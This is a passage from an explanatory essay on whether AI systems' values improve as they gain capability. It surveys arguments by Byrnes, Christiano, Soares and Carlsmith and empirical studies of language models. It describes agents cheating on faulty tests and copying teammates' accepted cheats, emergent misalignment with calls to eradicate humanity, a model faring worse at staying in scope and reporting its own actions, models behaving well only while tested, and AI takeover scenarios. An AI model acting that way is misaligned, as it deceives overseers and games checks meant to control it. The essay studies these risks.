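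Defenders of Pope's approach reply that, measured in yes-or-no choices, the human learning process needs only a little more selection to produce a very kind agent. Suppose only one person in a thousand is as kind to the weak as we would want an AI to be. Finding that person takes about ten choices, each of which halves the group. Even if only one person in 100 million is kind enough, it takes about 27. But developers may struggle to identify the kind systems, because they can select only for behaviour they can observe, and an unkind system may behave well while it is weak.

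Copying the process would also require knowing how it works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a mechanism in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He thinks an inborn brain reward, which he calls Approval Reward, makes us feel good when someone we are dealing with is pleased and bad when they are upset. It also acts when we imagine what our friends would think, so we follow norms and take pride in doing so even when nobody is watching.

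The theory is speculative, but it would help explain why outside pressure so often turned into real values in people. For instance, Mormons first gave up polygamy under federal pressure, and their children then wanted the approval of a community that rejected it. An AI without a similar reward for approval might respond to the same pressure only while someone was applying it. Byrnes describes a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want its owner to notice it following the rules, which would give it a reason to deceive the owner.

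Byrnes also thinks that human institutions depend on Approval Reward, and that a government and economy designed as if everyone were a potential thief would be hopeless. If he is right, law and trade might not work nearly as well among AI systems as they do among people, even if the systems were equally powerful. Language models may be a partial exception, because they learn by imitating people, who have this reward. Byrnes says they show some of the same behaviour but doesn't judge whether it would last in more powerful models.

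### Caring about humans a little

Humans might survive even if an AI cared about them only a little. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted all the Sun's energy would give up very little by leaving the Earth its share. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI could well be kind enough to make such a small sacrifice.

He defines kindness as a willingness to spend some resources on helping weaker agents get what they want. He estimates that humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources this way, which is more than 2,000 times the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will have less than a millionth as much kindness as we do. Developers also reward AI systems for being helpful, whereas human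 kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it.

Christiano's optimism is limited. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he thinks humanity should work hard to prevent one. He also grants that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training included enough cases in which kindness was a serious handicap.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, replied that caring about the preferences of weaker agents can mean many different things. For instance, an AI might grant people's wishes and so let them ruin themselves. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to give it what it wanted.

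Christiano answered that ordinary people try something else when they discover that those they are helping hate the help. He added that people don't need a perfect theory of others' preferences to avoid killing them. Byrnes agrees that ordinary people would react this way but attributes it to Approval Reward, which an AI might lack. The exchange led Soares to take somewhat more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive and alter them to suit itself.

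A stronger motive can also outweigh a little kindness. People spend some money on protecting animals, but much more on raising and killing them for food. Competition could have a similar effect, because AI systems that used resources on humans might fall behind rivals that didn't. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when supporting humans takes few resources and the AI isn't struggling to survive.

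Yudkowsky and Soares later made a fuller case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it may have many reasons for acting that way. They also think an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit them.

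They give several examples of an AI that cares about people in the wrong way. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if people outgrew them. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might copy human minds into a computer and leave them alone, and the first person to master the system could become a permanent dictator.

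Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer these examples as predictions, and they think an AI probably wouldn't care about humans even this much. The examples show that the target could be narrow, but not how likely training is to miss it. Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems encounter concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in training, because they learn from human writing. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive success, so evolution could not have made them directly want to maximise it. An AI can understand honesty without valuing it, but having the concept early makes it more likely that its motives will involve honesty as humans understand it.

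### Capability from imitation or from search

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that what makes an AI capable also affects how kind it is. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. An AI that is capable because it imitates skilled people will tend to copy their restraint too. An AI can also be capable because it searches for whatever actions will achieve its goals, and Byrnes thinks such an AI will be ruthless unless its developers find a way to prevent it.

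If an AI's goal is to keep someone happy, its most reliable plan may be to drug them by force. If its developers penalise lying, it may learn to lie without getting caught. Byrnes argues that evolution prevented such behaviour in humans by giving them social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to do the same for AI.

Byrnes believes that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that imitation could never produce superintelligence. In a reply to a reader, he imagined sealing millions of AI systems in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences, as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to judge ideas by their results, and that what they had learned from people would matter less and less over time.

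The reader objected that humans invented their sciences by pursuing results, yet their social instincts kept them from becoming ruthless. An AI that began by imitating humans might keep something like those instincts as it learned new things. Another objection was that developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, so fewer of the models' abilities now come from imitation. This weakens Byrnes's account of language models, but it also means the pressure he worries about is already part of their training.

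Byrnes's argument also brings out a difference between people and AI. Humans have gained almost all their power since the Stone Age from knowledge, tools and institutions, while their brains have kept much the same design. If inborn instincts support kindness, they survived because nothing was rebuilding the brain. But developers often make an AI more capable by training it further, which changes the same network that holds its values. Human history is therefore much better evidence about an AI that is given new tools than about one that is trained further.

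### Carlsmith's dilemma

The worry about learned values seems to apply to people as well. If an agent with slightly wrong values would ruin the world once it had enough power, giving almost anyone that power should be disastrous too, because no two people have exactly the same values. But if many people could be trusted with it, values can differ somewhat without disaster, and the danger from AI may be smaller than it first appears.

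Carlsmith gives examples of people who agree about everyday life but would want very different things if they had unlimited power. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which everyone has wonderful experiences inside a simulation, but Yudkowsky thinks such a future would destroy most of what matters. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness would fill the universe with bliss, while those who want only to minimise suffering might prefer it empty. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that nobody should trust even their own future self, because reading a book might change their values slightly.

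Carlsmith doesn't accept that extreme conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI that wanted only paperclips. He also gives the obvious reply that AI systems differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another. This may well be true, but the argument then depends on how much difference is safe. Suppose that, on some measure of values, two typical humans were 1 unit apart and a typical AI was 10 units from either.

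| Largest safe difference | Another human with unlimited power | An AI with unlimited power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | Disastrous | Disastrous |
| 3 units | Safe | Disastrous |
| 20 units | Safe | Safe |

We can't determine from history which row is correct, because no human has ever had unlimited power. The conduct of dictators shows that some humans would be dangerous with it, but not that a typical human would be.

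*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, an essay Stafiniak (2026) wrote with the AI model Claude, presents a variant of the dilemma. If people as different as Aztec priests and modern Scandinavians would reach similar values after enough reflection, then a huge range of starting points must lead to the same values, so values are not fragile. If they would not, there is no single set of human values for an AI to miss. But agreement among humans would show only that the differences among humans are harmless, and an AI could differ in ways that no human does. And even if people never agreed on an ideal future, nearly all of them would consider some futures terrible, such as one in which everyone is dead.

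Carlsmith also questions whether a safe AI needs the right long-term goals. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks small errors matter less for that purpose. An AI with a slightly odd idea of cats can still recognise nearly every photograph of one, but the possible image it rates as most catlike might look nothing like a cat. Likewise, two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both refuse to lie in almost every real situation. Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of powerful systems whose motives nobody understands.

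### How much the human trend should change our estimate

Bayes' theorem shows how much support the human record could give to optimism about AI. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Call H the hypothesis that agents with good learned values generally keep them as they gain power. Suppose we begin by giving H a probability of 50%. If H is true, the chance that people would have become less violent and more inclusive as they grew more capable is 0.9. If H is false, the chance is 0.6, because law, trade and deterrence could have improved people's conduct anyway. The probability of H given the trend is then:

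P(H | trend) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

The trend therefore raises the probability of H from 50% to only 60%, or from 10% to about 14%. The size of the increase depends on how much likelier the trend is if H is true than if it is false, as the table shows for a starting probability of 50%.

| Chance of the trend if H is false | Probability of H after seeing the trend |
|---|---|
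| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90% |

To justify the bottom row, someone would have to show that incentives and constraints were very unlikely to produce the trend by themselves.

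## How the values of language models change as they grow more capable

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a more direct test of whether values improve with capability than human history does. Researchers can give a weak model and a strong one the same moral choice and compare the results. But stronger models are usually newer, and developers have often worked harder to train them to behave well, so an improvement may come from that training rather than from greater capability.

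### Preferences from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. The list of 500 events included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the models had to answer A or B. The team repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often a model chose each event.

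They then estimated a utility for each event, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because a model's choices vary between attempts, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks event x over event y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the favoured event about 84% of the time. The team fitted the utilities to some of the choices and checked whether they predicted the rest. If they do, the model's preferences are coherent, but that doesn't make them good. A consistent sadist would pass this test too.

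Models that were more capable, as measured by scores on a broad multiple-choice exam, had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also had utilities more similar to each other's, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text.

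More capable models were also generally more averse to gaining power through physical force, though a few were exceptions. They moderately favoured gaining power by other means, but this preference showed no trend with capability. More capable models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The optimistic argument depends on AI systems keeping their values as they gain power, but keeping them is welcome only if they are good, because a system that keeps bad values is harder to correct.

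The most widely quoted results are exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and one atheist life as much as about ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These ratios may exaggerate the preferences behind them, because a mild preference can produce a large ratio when a model barely responds to the number of lives. The team assumed that the utility of saving N lives from a group is a × ln(N) + b. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. Suppose a is 0.2, which is a weak response to the number of lives, and the gap is 0.46. The exchange rate is about ten to one, but if each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American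 life only about 68% of the time.

The forced choice creates another difficulty, because a model can't answer that it has no preference. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to pick option A regardless of what it was, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick option B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted utilities better at predicting the models' other choices, which supports their interpretation.

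### Whether the preferences guide conduct

A model may choose consistently between A and B without acting on those preferences elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities in a similar way, and these predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

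Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply told to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence that a model is motivated to act on them.

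This may go too far, because steady quality is compatible with having values. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a client she likes and one she doesn't. The models did produce worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and judges preferred that work only 40.5% of the time. So some values affected the models' behavior, but the fitted utilities poorly predicted which ones.

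### Whom models treat as deserving concern

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that language models answering questionnaires strongly endorse helping everyone impartially and strongly reject harming some people to benefit others. Concern for animals is a harder test, because the human text that models learn from mostly presents eating and using animals as normal.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 remarks, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models identified 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating against animals because of their species) but rated only 34% morally wrong. More capable models did not consistently rate more of them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 30% wrong, its successor 19% and the next version 21%. For Google's Gemini models, the share fell by about six percentage points with each version.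 Newer models may simply be less likely to criticise what users say, so this is weak evidence that concern for animals declined.

Tests of behavior avoid that problem. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents for customers who never mentioned animals. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time and the other nine models did worse, partly because the harmful option was always the closest match to the request. In a second version, the models' instructions described the agency as an ethical company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" on a trip.

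| Model | Avoided exploitation, neutral agency | Avoided exploitation, ethical agency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (older) | about 37% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (newer) | 19% | about 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (older) | about 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (newer) | 21% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 94% |

In both pairs, the newer model treated animals worse than the older one by default, but better once the company's values were in its instructions. Greater capability seems to have made these models better at acting on values they are given. The same skill might serve a company with worse values, though the study didn't test that.

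*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on a simulated farm, where nine models drove tractors to collect corn and had to decide whether to run over animals in the way. Going around an animal usually used two units of fuel from a tank of about 200. When the instructions said that the drivers' morality would count towards their score, the models ran the animal over in anywhere from 0.4% of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini), but the ranking did not follow capability. Without that line, all six models with a reasoning mode ran the animal over in more than 84% of encounters. Even with it, adding four sentences about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18%. All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

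### Learning from nine centuries of text

If greater capability doesn't widen a model's moral concern by itself, developers might try to teach models how human morals have changed. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built tools for this in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems trained on today's opinions would entrench today's moral mistakes, much as a system trained in 1700 might have entrenched slavery.

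The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents, nearly all in English. They then trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model further on each century's text, producing 18 models to represent people from nine centuries. To compare the models' values, they asked them 5,104 questions and summarized the answers in 19 numbers covering areas such as moral rules and worldviews.

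The project sets three tasks for an AI system that learns from these historical models:

- In the first, the AI has to keep up with values as they change from century to century.
- In the second, it has to anticipate them, and it scores better the closer its values are to those of later centuries.
- In the third, the AI's answers also alter the historical model it is talking to, as a popular chatbot might alter its users' opinions. The score depends on whether that model moves towards later values.

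Qiu and colleagues supplied two kinds of baseline algorithm. Lifelong algorithms keep updating the AI as new preferences arrive, and extrapolative algorithms project the past trend forward. The researchers present these baselines as a first demonstration that algorithms can make progress on the problem, and they set up a public leaderboard for better ones.

The scoring assumes that later values are better, which is hard to establish for the moral circle. An AI could score well by learning to follow whatever values are popular. Extrapolation can also fail, as it did for the researchers who predicted that Americans' implicit biases would keep falling after 2020. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before any medieval text, so its thirteenth-century version probably kept many modern attitudes.

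### Narrow training that spreads

Further training can also unintentionally damage a model's values. In a study later published in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice to use violence to get money quickly and calls to eradicate humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

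The effect is real but less general than it first appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then repeated the procedure with a different random seed. Only two of the 12 became significantly worse both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Across all the models, larger ones tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of 0.67), as did those that had behaved better beforehand.

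The wider misbehaviour appeared late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before it began, so developers who know what to look for could often avoid it by stopping early.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used 13 kinds of bad training data, such as wrong financial advice, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. They scored each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

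shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaved 10% of the time before training and 55% afterwards would score 0.5. The table shows the average shift for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
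| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Size made no clear difference here (rank correlation about −0.1). This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because all of these models have far fewer than 200 billion parameters. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, which is some evidence that newer models retain good behaviour better. But the training method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual design untouched, so its small change may be an artefact of that method. Gemma-4-31B also showed a large rise in deception, with a shift of 0.425, despite its low average.

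These experiments are one reason human history is a poor guide to how further training affects models. Learning to cut corners at work doesn't normally lead a person to recommend exterminating humanity. In some models, good behaviour learned in one round of training was easy to undo in the next.

### Cheating among AI agents

Models that behave well can also stop doing so without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents had to write programs and pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. They could pass the faulty test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

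In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every visible cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation but largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

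The models' weights never changed, so the difference came from what the agents saw around them. How honest they were depended largely on what others appeared to get away with, as it often does with people. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and only two did after a second.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the best evidence that a strong recent model can do better. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Among OpenAI's models, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and 58% for the recent GPT-5.6 Terra, but to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also recent. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

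### The models that developers release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting its own actions. This is one case, but it shows that a more capable model can behave worse than its predecessor even when its developer was trying to improve both capability and behaviour.

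Selective release also makes comparisons between released models harder to trust. If each new model were equally likely to behave better or worse than the last, and developers released only the better ones, the public would see steady moral improvement even though greater capability did not cause it.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model would do something disastrous in one high-stakes situation in 10,000, then 1,000 realistic tests would miss it about 90% of the time. A much more capable model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. In the travel-booking study, a check of 3,120 transcripts found no sign that the models had noticed they were being tested, but this result applies only to models like those. Testers cannot safely give a model power that they are unable to take back, so we can only guess how it would behave with unchecked power.

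Developers' own risk assessments have the same problem. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that rating that October and agreed with it as a best guess. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do much harm, rather than that their training or the company's safeguards had made them safe. If METR is right, the risk will rise as the models become more capable unless their values or the safeguards also improve.
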